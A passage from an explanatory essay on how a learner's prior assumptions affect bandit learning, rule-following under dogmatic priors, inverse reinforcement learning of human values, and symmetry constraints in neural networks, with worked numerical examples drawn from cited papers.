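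The paper calls this construction "rather contrived", but a moral rule could have a similar effect. For example, a rule might forbid the assistant from asking patients how much alcohol they drink. That question is rarely the most helpful reply in itself, but the patient's answer can show which advice is safe.

A designer can estimate the prior from earlier tasks, as in Baxter's model. For yes-or-no payoffs and unrelated options, Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of earlier tasks proportional to 1/TV². To keep the loss fixed as the task length H grows, TV must shrink as 1/H², so the number of earlier tasks grows as H⁴ and a task twice as long requires 16 times as many.

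Their simulations suggest that a designer should also estimate how the options are related. The tasks had ten steps and six options, in two groups with correlated payoffs. A learner that estimated both the average payoffs and the correlations from 5,000 earlier tasks performed nearly as well as one given the true prior, while a learner that estimated only the averages levelled off well below that level.

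### How large the grain of truth must be

According to a familiar argument about Bayesian learning, enough data will correct any prior that gives the truth a probability above zero (a "grain of truth"), so the designer need only avoid certainty. Simchowitz and colleagues accept this for very long horizons but consider it uninformative for short ones. A news site, for example, may get only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

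*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) calculates how Thompson sampling's loss depends on p, the prior probability of the true situation. The paper studies two options and two possible situations, and measures the loss against a learner that always picks the best option. In the worst case, the total loss over H steps is of order √(H/p) when p is small and √((1−p)H) when p is close to 1.

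Ignoring constant factors, over H = 10,000 steps these formulas give a loss of 10 when p is 99%, 1,000 when it is 1%, and 10,000 when it is 0.01%. The last figure equals the number of steps, so the learner may lose a fixed amount at every step. For a fixed p, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as H grows, consistent with the grain-of-truth argument, but it becomes small only once H is much larger than 1/p.

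A wide prior does much less harm than a confident but wrong one. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, studied Thompson sampling when each action's payoff is a sum of d features with unknown weights, plus noise. They show that a wide prior adds a one-off amount of regret (payoff lost by not choosing the best action) from early exploration, whereas an earlier bound multiplied the regret over the whole task by the prior's width. With ten features, 10,000 steps, noise of size 1 and a prior with a spread of 10, the earlier bound is about 10,000 and the new one about 1,100, of which 100 comes from the prior's width, ignoring constants and logarithms.

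The theorem assumes that the weights are drawn from that wide distribution. It therefore gives the penalty for being uncertain about weights that do vary, and doesn't strictly apply when a designer widens a prior as a precaution.

### Options that the learner never tries

A small enough prior probability can prevent the learner from ever collecting the data that would correct it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with the same rewards as the medicines assistant. Safe options yield a reward of 1/2, and risky ones yield 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. The learner's prior assigns a probability of only 1/H² to a risky option yielding 3/4.

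Suppose the assistant will handle 1,000 questions, and a designer who distrusts medical advice from machines sets the prior probability of a favourable clinic at one in a million. Thompson sampling then has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each question directly, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever doing so. In a favourable clinic, the assistant satisfies about 250 fewer patients than it could have, and the average loss over both kinds of clinic is about 125 patients. A bound in the same paper limits the average loss with the true prior to about 26 patients.

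This is compatible with the grain-of-truth argument. If the prior stayed at one in a million and the assistant handled billions of questions, it would eventually try direct answers and discover that they work. Cai and colleagues explain that the problem stays fixed as the horizon grows in the reassuring theorems, but can become harder in the worst-case ones. A designer usually has one horizon in mind, and whether a prior probability is large or small depends on that horizon.

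Cai and colleagues also prove that, averaged over tasks, a wrong prior adds at most √(KD/2) to the usual bound on the loss per step, where K is the number of options and D is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the prior for each option. Suppose there are two options, each good in half of all tasks, and the prior gives each a 45% chance of being good. The penalty is at most 0.07 per step, however long the task is, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing for these priors beyond nine steps. But the penalty doesn't shrink as the task gets longer, and the counterexample shows that in general it can't.

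A good prior is also valuable largely because it lets the learner ignore unlikely options. Suppose a learner has 1,000 options and 10,000 steps, and a correct prior leaves only ten options with more than a 1/H chance of being best. Cai and colleagues' bound on the loss per step then falls from 0.59 to 0.16. But because the learner doesn't test the other 990 options, it probably won't find out if the prior is wrong about one of them.

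### Prohibitions that prevent their own test

Thompson sampling tries each option in proportion to its chance of being best, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward can keep choosing poor actions forever, even when its prior gives the truth substantial probability. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment.

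"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs, for any computable policy, a "dogmatic prior" that keeps the agent following that policy. The prior gives most of its probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The rest goes to ordinary worlds.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that ordinary worlds have a combined probability of about 1%. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so the agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from it. While it follows the policy, the punishing world and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, so their probabilities never change and the 1% grain of truth has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

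The policy can be very bad. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any bandit option with an expected reward above zero. It also describes a prediction task in which the agent gets only a third of the answers right, fewer than by random guessing. Added exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. A learner that sometimes acts as if it were in an ordinary world will discover that no punishment follows.

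In the same way, a prohibition can stop an agent from gathering the evidence that would test it. Suppose a designer gives an agent a strong prior that some kind of action does serious harm. The agent avoids the action and no harm occurs, as the prior predicted. The result would be the same if the action were safe, so a long record of obedience is no evidence that the rule is right, although people who inspect the record may take it as confirmation.

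Some prohibitions, however, are meant to stop the agent from gathering this evidence, because the test itself could do the harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a prohibition is mistaken, and one trial would show whether it is. If it is mistaken, the agent would then gain 0.25 on each of 1,000 later steps, so the expected gain from the trial is 2.5. That gain doesn't justify a trial that could kill a patient, so the agent should not run it, even if it never learns whether the prohibition is mistaken.

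A prohibition may also express part of the goal rather than a prediction about reward. A designer who forbids the assistant to deceive patients need not think that deceived patients are less satisfied. If honesty is part of the goal, as fairness is on Sterkenburg's reading, evidence that patients enjoy being deceived doesn't count against the rule, and keeping the rule means accepting less reward.

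Neither defence covers a rule based on a factual guess that someone could test safely, such as the guess that the assistant gives poor advice about medicines. The bandit theorems assume that the learner's only evidence comes from its own actions, but a designer can often find another source. For example, pharmacists could grade draft answers that the assistant never sends to patients. The assistant would still follow the rule, and people could learn whether the rule is needed.

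### When every candidate is wrong

So far, the learner has given the truth some probability. But a designer's assumptions may exclude it, as the lists of features did when people accepted life-saving lies. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what Thompson sampling does when it has two options and two models of their payoffs, both of which may be wrong. The outcome depends on whether the same option is best under both models, and on which model better predicts each option's payoffs.

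Suppose patients now rate each reply on a numerical scale, with a variance of 1. Direct answers have a true average rating of 6 and referrals 5, so answering is better. Each pair of numbers in the table gives a model's predicted average rating for answering and then for referring. The learner starts with equal probabilities for the two models.

| Case | Model A | Model B | What the learner does in the long run | Average loss per step |
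|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4, 5 | 2, 5 | Always refers | 1 |
| Self-confirming | 6, 2 | 3, 5 | Settles on A or B, with equal chances | 0 or 1 |
| Uniform dominance by A | 6.5, 5.5 | 3, 8 | Settles on A and answers | 0 |
| Uniform dominance by B | 9, 1 | 5, 5.5 | Settles on B and refers | 1 |
| Self-defeating | 8, 5 | 6, 7 | Keeps switching between them | 0.5 |

Under agreement, the learner always follows the shared recommendation, so it has a lasting loss only if that recommendation is wrong. Under uniform dominance, one model predicts both options better, and the learner eventually uses it. Dai and colleagues list no lasting loss for this case, but they assume the dominant model recommends the better option. The fourth row shows that a model can predict both options more accurately and still rank them wrongly.

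In the self-confirming case, each model is better at predicting the option it recommends. Model B greatly underestimates direct answers, but a learner that has settled on B only refers, and B predicts referrals perfectly. Chance early in learning determines which model the learner settles on, so a mistaken prohibition can persist even if it began with no more probability than the alternative.

Occasional random choices don't solve this problem. Suppose the learner follows its preferred model but chooses at random on a tenth of its steps. Once it favours B, it answers directly about 5% of the time. Each direct answer supports A as strongly, on average, as each referral supports B, so the evidence for B still accumulates 19 times as fast. A learner that averaged the ratings for each option would find that answering directly is better. This learner fails because it considers only two models,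 neither of which is right about both options.

In the self-defeating case, each model overestimates the value of the option it recommends. Using a model therefore produces evidence against it, and the learner keeps switching between the two models however much data it collects. Dai and colleagues find both patterns in a firm that is learning how price affects demand. If the firm overestimates customers' sensitivity to price, it eventually settles on one price, which may be wrong, but if it underestimates that sensitivity, it may switch between two prices for ever.

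Endless switching among all the candidate models requires a mixture of them at which the evidence balances out, and this becomes less likely as the number of models grows. If the models' errors are random and symmetric, such a mixture exists with probability 2^(1−m) for m models, or one in 512 for ten. With many models, learning therefore tends to eliminate all but a few, and those that remain need not include the one that leads to the best decisions.

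### Choosing how firm to make a rule

On a short task, the accuracy of a prior matters more than whether the constraint is soft or hard. If a soft constraint gives the forbidden option a 1% chance of being best, a learner using Thompson sampling has about a 10% chance of trying that option in ten decisions. It will probably finish without testing the constraint, as a learner under a hard constraint always would.

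On a long task with H decisions, a designer who wants the learner to be able to correct a rule should give the exception a probability well above 1/H. With 1,000 decisions, a probability of 1% leads to about ten trials of the exception, or fewer if the early ones go badly, while one in 10,000 usually leads to none. The learner also needs a method that explores and a set of models that can represent the exception.

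A very small probability isn't enough to make a rule hold without exception. Over ten million decisions, a learner that gives the forbidden option a one-in-a-million chance of being best would try it about ten times. A dogmatic prior is no safer, because Leike and Hutter's agent may abandon its policy when it expects almost no reward from following it. Removing the option avoids both problems, but the learner can then never correct the rule by its own experiments. People have to gather the evidence in some other way and change the rule if it proves wrong.

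## Why inferring values from behaviour needs assumptions about people

An agent that cannot safely test a moral rule may find evidence about it in people's behaviour. If pharmacists refuse to mislead patients even when honesty is awkward, they probably think deceiving patients is wrong. But people also make mistakes, so a system that learns from their behaviour has to decide which actions reflect their values and which are errors.

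### From actions back to rewards

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function from examples of someone's policy. A reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does, which is a reason for IRL that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes. A learner that has inferred why a driver slows down near schools can also drive sensibly in an unfamiliar town.

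To infer rewards from actions, the learner needs a behavioural model, a rule that links what people want to what they do. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If telling the truth is worth one point more than lying, a person tells the truth 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3.

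Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People recognise that the student underestimated how long the work would take, as people often do. A learner that attributed the delay to a preference for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

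### One habit, four explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

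Suppose Ana's friends often ask what she thinks of their presents. She could tell the truth, but she always tells a white lie. An assistant that will answer messages for her considers four explanations.

| What Ana values | How she chooses | What the assistant should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Lying scores 1, truth scores 0 | Perfect planner: takes the best action | Lie |
| Lying scores 0, truth scores 1 | Anti-rational planner: takes the worst action | Tell the truth |
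| Both score 0 | Indifferent planner: lies whatever the scores are | Either |
| Lying scores 0, truth scores 1 | Gives in to social pressure | Tell the truth |

All four fit her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is.

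More observations of Ana do not help the assistant choose between the four explanations. All four give the same probability to everything she does, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the prior. This would be true even if the assistant knew what Ana would do in every possible situation.

If rewards run from −1 to 1, an assistant that always lies for Ana could lose the maximum of 2 points per message, because she may value the truth at 1 and a lie at −1. Tossing a coin to decide whether to lie limits the expected loss to 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum when any reward function is possible.

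### Why simplicity does not settle it

Learners often avoid no-free-lunch results by preferring simple explanations, and the explanation that Ana is anti-rational looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Their argument has four steps. The bit counts below are added for illustration.

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the person, and suppose that it is 1,000 bits long.
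2. An instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns this into a program for the policy. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the policy needs at most 1,010.
3. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate explanation. It can wrap the policy in an indifferent planner with zero reward, or give a perfect planner a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. At 10 more bits, the total is at most 1,020.
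4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length.

The degenerate explanations are therefore always close to the simplest, but a learner might still prefer the true one. If the true explanation were the shortest, a prior that halved the probability for every extra bit would favour it over a degenerate one 20 bits longer by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true explanation to be considerably longer than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture.

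One argument for these assumptions is that the true explanation of people's behaviour has to specify so much. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the digits of their social security numbers. A person's policy, meaning how they would act in each situation, includes what they would pay, but a full account of their values must also include how much of each offer was a mistake. People disagree about such questions across cultures, and the same person may change their mind. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating values from errors without finding one.

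These points are suggestive but not decisive. Human behaviour is complicated, so the true explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. A simple answer may also exist even if a long search hasn't found one, as has happened in physics.

The reversed explanation is a harder problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. An instruction to choose the action with the largest score is about as long as one to choose the action with the smallest, and a reward function is about as long as its negative. The programming language may determine which version is a few bits shorter. The learner therefore needs a basis other than length for assuming that people pursue what they value rather than avoid it.

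### Can a designer do without normative assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann call such a reason a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about people's rewards or planners that cannot be learned from observation alone. Examples are that people usually choose well when a decision is easy and they have time to think, and that an action was probably a mistake if the person later regrets it. These are value-laden priors because they define what counts as choosing well.

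Asking Ana what she values also requires an assumption, because her answer is itself behaviour that each explanation can account for. If she says she wishes she were more honest, she may mean it, or she may want to make a good impression. The assistant learns about her values from her answer only if it assumes that people are usually sincere in such conversations.

Inferring a person's values would require assumptions even if we could look inside their head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than her opponent's, or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think his cards are better. A programmer who could read Alice's decision procedure could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from her opponent's confidence. But the programmer would need to know what the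 variables in the procedure stand for, and nobody has labelled those in a human brain.

A designer could also ban the known degenerate explanations one by one. For instance, requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the indifferent planner with zero reward. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a new degenerate explanation can still satisfy such a rule by treating the person as indifferent in half of all situations and as planning perfectly in the rest.

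Their conclusion therefore holds for a learner that has only a policy and a preference for simplicity. It doesn't imply that the assumptions needed to infer values must be detailed or controversial. People often agree about what others want, which suggests that they already share many of the assumptions a machine would need.

### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner could infer rewards with weak assumptions. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grid worlds, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were versions of these that also made random mistakes. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, always assuming that the demonstrator planned the same way across similar tasks.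 The table shows the share of the available reward that an ideal planner collected using the inferred reward function, averaged over the twelve demonstrators.

| Where the model of the demonstrator came from | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
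| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the demonstrator's biases worked better than assuming a fixed model of the demonstrator, but only when the network had extra help. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations came with the true reward function. In the successful version without known rewards, the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted to the demonstrator, which acted as a soft constraint in favour of rationality.

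The last row shows the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. When the researchers changed the walls of the grid worlds, the network with no starting point correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the network that began from an optimal planner. But the first network's inferred rewards were almost worthless, so a designer who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the wrong one.

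Shah and colleagues conclude that learning demonstrators' biases helps less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts. Their detailed results are more mixed. An exact planner with a fixed model beat the learned planners on all six demonstrators that made no random slips, but it collected less than half of the reward for four of the six that did, and it averaged 71.9% overall.

A correct assumption about bias can also save data. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a driver who must merge into another lane. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, so watching them reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver first starts to overtake if they like speed, but stays in lane if they don't. A learner that models the short-sightedness can therefore infer the preference from a single manoeuvre.

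Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 64 possible reward functions. For all but one type of bias, a person with the bias at some strength was more informative than a fully rational person, provided the learner modelled the bias correctly. When the learner instead treated a biased person as rational with random slips, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed random slips.

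### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Designers tend to choose a reasonable but slightly wrong model of human planning, and rarely assume anything as strange as an anti-rational planner. The error in the inferred rewards depends on what the model gets wrong.

A wrong value of β is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become faulty. They proved that, under the Boltzmann model, no error in β makes them faulty. If Ana tells the truth 73% of the time, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers that truth is worth one point more than lying. A learner that assumes β = 2 infers a difference of half a point, but still ranks truth above lying.

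That result assumes the learner knows the person's policy exactly. The choice of β matters more when there are few demonstrations, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in grid worlds that it was best to assume the expert was less reliable than they really were. Assuming the expert never makes mistakes is riskier. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, a learner that treated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators as optimal collected only 8.5% of the reward.

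Other errors can do much more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. At 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about what actions lead to, then under any of the standard models the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

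Suppose the learner assumes that a reward next year is worth 90% as much as one today. A gain of 90 now and a loss of 100 next year then cancel out, so the learner can't tell from behaviour whether a person's reward function includes both, and it may include them. If the person's true figure is 91%, the gain and loss are together worth −1 today. If both were a thousand times larger, they would be worth −1,000, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

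Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred values. Suppose Ana tells the truth 50.1% of the time. A tiny error could change this to 49.9%, and the learner would infer that she prefers lying. This mistake matters little if she is almost indifferent, but it is serious if she cares a great deal about honesty and is very unreliable at acting on it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found a worst case, in which a tiny bias at exactly the observed actions leads to a very large error. They then proved that, under two conditions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

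(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one.

One condition is that a learner with the right model could identify a single best reward function from the data. The other is log-concavity, and c measures its strength. Log-concavity roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

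They tested the relationship in grid worlds and in a spacecraft-landing game. In one test, they combined the play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed model came closer to how these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, the learner had to infer only one number in each task, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad.

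This largely explains the disagreement over discounting. Hong and colleagues also derived a bound for errors in the discount rate, and in their setting a small error does limited damage. Their learner considers a family of reward functions in which only one fits best, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with huge gains and losses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best fit and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. They agree that excluding some reward functions might restore a guarantee, provided the true one is not excluded.

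*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a positive result for another restricted case, in which the expert is slightly mistaken about the objective. It proves that the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert's own reward, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The expert must choose with some randomness, because the method uses that randomness to identify the reward.

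### Hidden biases and people who are still learning

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example of the ambiguity shown by Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, which are easy to dismiss as absurd. Suppose a patient chooses repeatedly between two remedies that work 50% and 20% of the time, and mistakes half of all failures for successes. To the patient, the remedies seem to work 75% and 60% of the time. If the patient uses Thompson sampling, their choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased patient whose remedies really work that often, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two patients apart.

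Biechy and colleagues show that intervention can reveal a different error, confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more heavily the more confident they are. The observer makes a person's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test assumes that the bias takes a particular form, and it would be wrong to make a patient's medicine fail in order to run it. It is not yet known whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias.

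Some people look irrational because they are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) shows that what an observer can infer about them depends on how it assumes they learn. If it assumes only that their average loss per step shrinks towards zero, it can find their best option but not how much better that option is. If it assumes that they become Boltzmann-rational with a known β, it can also infer how much better, because how often they choose a worse option shows how strongly they prefer the better one. An assistant needs this information to weigh Ana's honesty against her kindness.

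The records may also be incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note that a doctor may act on something missing from the patient's file. The decision then looks poor, and the learner may infer the wrong values from it. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal.

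The same issues arise when developers train language models on people's ratings. Some methods give less weight to every rating collected in a situation that tends to provoke bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discounts ratings from people who avoided the bias, and argues that the weight should also depend on the particular response.

### Inferring values from other values

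Even a learner with a perfect model of human error would see people act in only a small fraction of the situations that matter to them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from one, but anyone can guess that he would object to finding one there from what they already know about him, such as that he values his health.

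He proposes that machines should do the same. On his account, people value many things because of their expected effects on other things they value. Leaving aside some refinements about causation, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus, for each thing it affects,

(expected value if the outcome occurs) − (expected value if it does not).

Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −100 and staying well a value of 0. She believes vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A learner that knows how she values these outcomes and what she believes about the vaccine can work this out without seeing her choose.

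De Font-Reaulx gives no figure for the data this would save, but the formula suggests one. Suppose a person cares about 1,000 outcomes, and all their values derive from ten basic ones. If the learner had exact answers and knew all the person's beliefs, ten well-chosen valuations would determine the other 990. Describing how the person believes each outcome affects each basic value would take up to 10,000 numbers, but many of these beliefs are ordinary ones about the world, which the learner can get from other sources. The saving is therefore in data about values, and it is smallest for people with unusual beliefs.

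The proposal could also help out of distribution. De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could predict people's attitude to an unprecedented catastrophe by working out what harm the catastrophe would do to things they are known to value. Statistical methods would have no earlier cases to learn from. But the prediction would be only as good as the machine's understanding of the catastrophe's effects.

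He reports no experiment. He cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values, but this doesn't show that a few basic values generate the rest. A direct test would measure some of a person's values and beliefs, predict their other values, and compare the predictions with those of a purely statistical model. It would count against the proposal if the statistical model did as well with the same amount of data, or if people kept valuing a vaccine just as highly after learning that it didn't work. Moral values may be a difficult case, since someone may object to a lie while agreeing that it harms nothing else they care about. If people value many outcomes intrinsically in this way, the learner has to learn each of these values separately.

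The formula also does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal. If Miriam's basic values all change sign, every value derived from them changes sign too, and the set is just as coherent as before. A learner that sees her get vaccinated can tell which set is hers only if it assumes that she was trying to get what she values.

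## Experiments that vary how well the prior fits the task

Observing Miriam isn't enough to test the assumption that she pursues what she values. Experimenters can test other assumptions by building the task themselves, because they then know which assumption is true and can measure what happens when a learner starts from a false one.

The usual experiment compares a learner that makes an assumption with one that doesn't. If the learner with the assumption scores better, that is weak evidence that the assumption is correct, since many constraints help simply by making a learner less sensitive to random variation in its training data. A more informative experiment adds a learner whose assumption is just as strong but false. If the strength of the assumption alone explained the gain, this learner would improve as much.

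### A right symmetry and a wrong one

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, ran such an experiment with points in a ring-shaped area. A pattern of n petals radiates from the centre, and the learner must predict whether a point lies inside a petal. Turning the pattern by one nth of a circle leaves it unchanged, so n sets the size of the symmetry group. More petals also make the task harder, because the right answer changes more often around the ring (every 15 degrees with 12 petals).

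Adly compared five models, all built on the same small neural network with 1,185 adjustable weights:

- The right-symmetry model scores a point and its rotated copies and averages the scores, so it has to give all of them the same answer.
- The wrong-symmetry model averages over the same number of copies, but each turn is only 0.7 times as large as it should be.
- The augmented model sees all the rotated copies in training but only the original point when tested.
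- The weight-decay model has a general penalty on large weights, which Adly set to restrict the network about as much as the right symmetry does.
- The unconstrained model has none of these.

The table shows how many training examples four of the models needed before at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. Adly tried sample sizes from 50 to 6,400, doubling each time.

| Petals | Right symmetry | No constraint | Weight decay | Wrong symmetry |
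|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | never | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never | never |

With three to eight petals, the wrong symmetry needed between 4 and 16 times as many examples as no constraint, and with 12 petals it never reached the target. Weight decay saved no examples at any number of petals, so the advantage of the right symmetry didn't come from restricting the network in general. (With one or two petals, all the models needed the same number of examples.)

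The three-petal task suggests why the wrong symmetry does harm without making the task impossible. With the wrong symmetry, the model averages over turns of 0°, 84° and 168° instead of 0°, 120° and 240°. If the network produces a smooth wave with three peaks, the correct turns line the peaks up, whereas the wrong turns mostly cancel them and leave a wave about 13% as high. The network can still give the right answers, but only by learning a pattern strong enough to make up for this cancelling.

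### How large was the saving?

In theory, a symmetry group of size n cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about n. Adly tests this with a relative rate, the number of times the saving doubles each time the number of petals doubles. The theory predicts a rate of 1. In the main experiment, the rate was 1.28 for the right symmetry, −0.04 for weight decay and −0.77 for the wrong symmetry.

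The figure of 1.28 is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.92 to 2.05 if every entry in the table is assumed to be exact. A wider interval that also allows for differences between runs is −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. Adly computed the wider interval from a smaller repeat of the experiment, which gave an estimate of 0.47. In that repeat, with 12 petals, the network with the right symmetry needed 1,600 examples and the unconstrained network needed 3,200, a twofold saving instead of a sixteenfold one. The rate also depended on the accuracy required, falling from 0.96 at a target of 70% to 0.14 at 85%.

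Because the sample sizes doubled at each step, the experiment could measure savings only in whole doublings, which may have pushed the rate towards the predicted value. Adly tried a finer set of sample sizes with four, six and eight petals and got a rate of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. This result is inconclusive, partly because the largest sample was 1,600 and the unconstrained network never reached the target with eight petals. Adly calls the study "exploratory" because the design was not publicly registered beforehand and the relative rate replaced the planned measure after the first results.

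Adly is most confident about the wrong symmetry. The abstract supports the claim that a wrong symmetry is worse than none with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, but that interval compares the wrong symmetry with the right one. The interval for the wrong symmetry against no constraint runs from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. However, the rate measures whether the harm grows as petals are added, and the table shows a large harm at three petals that does not grow steadily afterwards, so the table is better evidence of harm than the rate, although each entry comes from only five runs.

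### Teaching the symmetry through examples

A designer could also teach a symmetry through examples instead of building it in. In the main experiment, the augmented model never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals, whatever the sample size. But when Adly also averaged the model's scores over the rotated copies at test time, its accuracy was identical to that of the right-symmetry model throughout training in all 245 pairs of runs. With this change, the two models are mathematically the same, because both average the same network over the same copies in training and in use.

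The same choice arises with impartiality. A model could be trained on every ordering of the people in each dispute, but its verdicts on new disputes might still change when people are swapped. Averaging its verdicts over every ordering, as in Tahmasebi and Weber's analysis, would guarantee that they don't change.

Adly also replaced up to 30% of the training labels with labels that break the symmetry, and the rate stayed between 1.12 and 1.24. This shows that a correct assumption can remain useful when some training labels are wrong. The experiment did not examine a partly false assumption, because the test answers remained perfectly symmetric.

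### Symmetries that are partly false

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) varied how closely the task obeyed rotational symmetry. Networks learned to predict changes in simulated clouds of points, under a rule that either treated all directions alike or depended to some degree on one fixed direction. They were trained on a limited range of orientations and tested on all orientations. Across 25 combinations of sample size and degree of symmetry breaking, the network with built-in rotational symmetry had the lower error in at least 24.

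When the symmetry held exactly, increasing the sample to 512 examples reduced the symmetric network's error from 0.80 to 0.44 but, surprisingly, raised the unconstrained network's error from 1.70 to 2.25. With the number of training updates fixed, more examples from familiar orientations made the unconstrained network worse at unfamiliar ones. An assumption that is only roughly true can therefore work better than no assumption when the data don't cover the cases that matter, as the earlier argument about extrapolation suggests.

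Imposing a symmetry can also discard useful information even when the correct rule respects it. *To Augment or Not to Augment* (2025) proves that a symmetric network trained in the usual way learns the same thing whether the examples keep their original orientations or appear in every orientation. For example, if records of disputes usually name the person at fault second, an impartial learner can't use that clue. This is a drawback if the aim is to predict the records, but a designer who wants impartial judgements may want the learner to ignore the clue.

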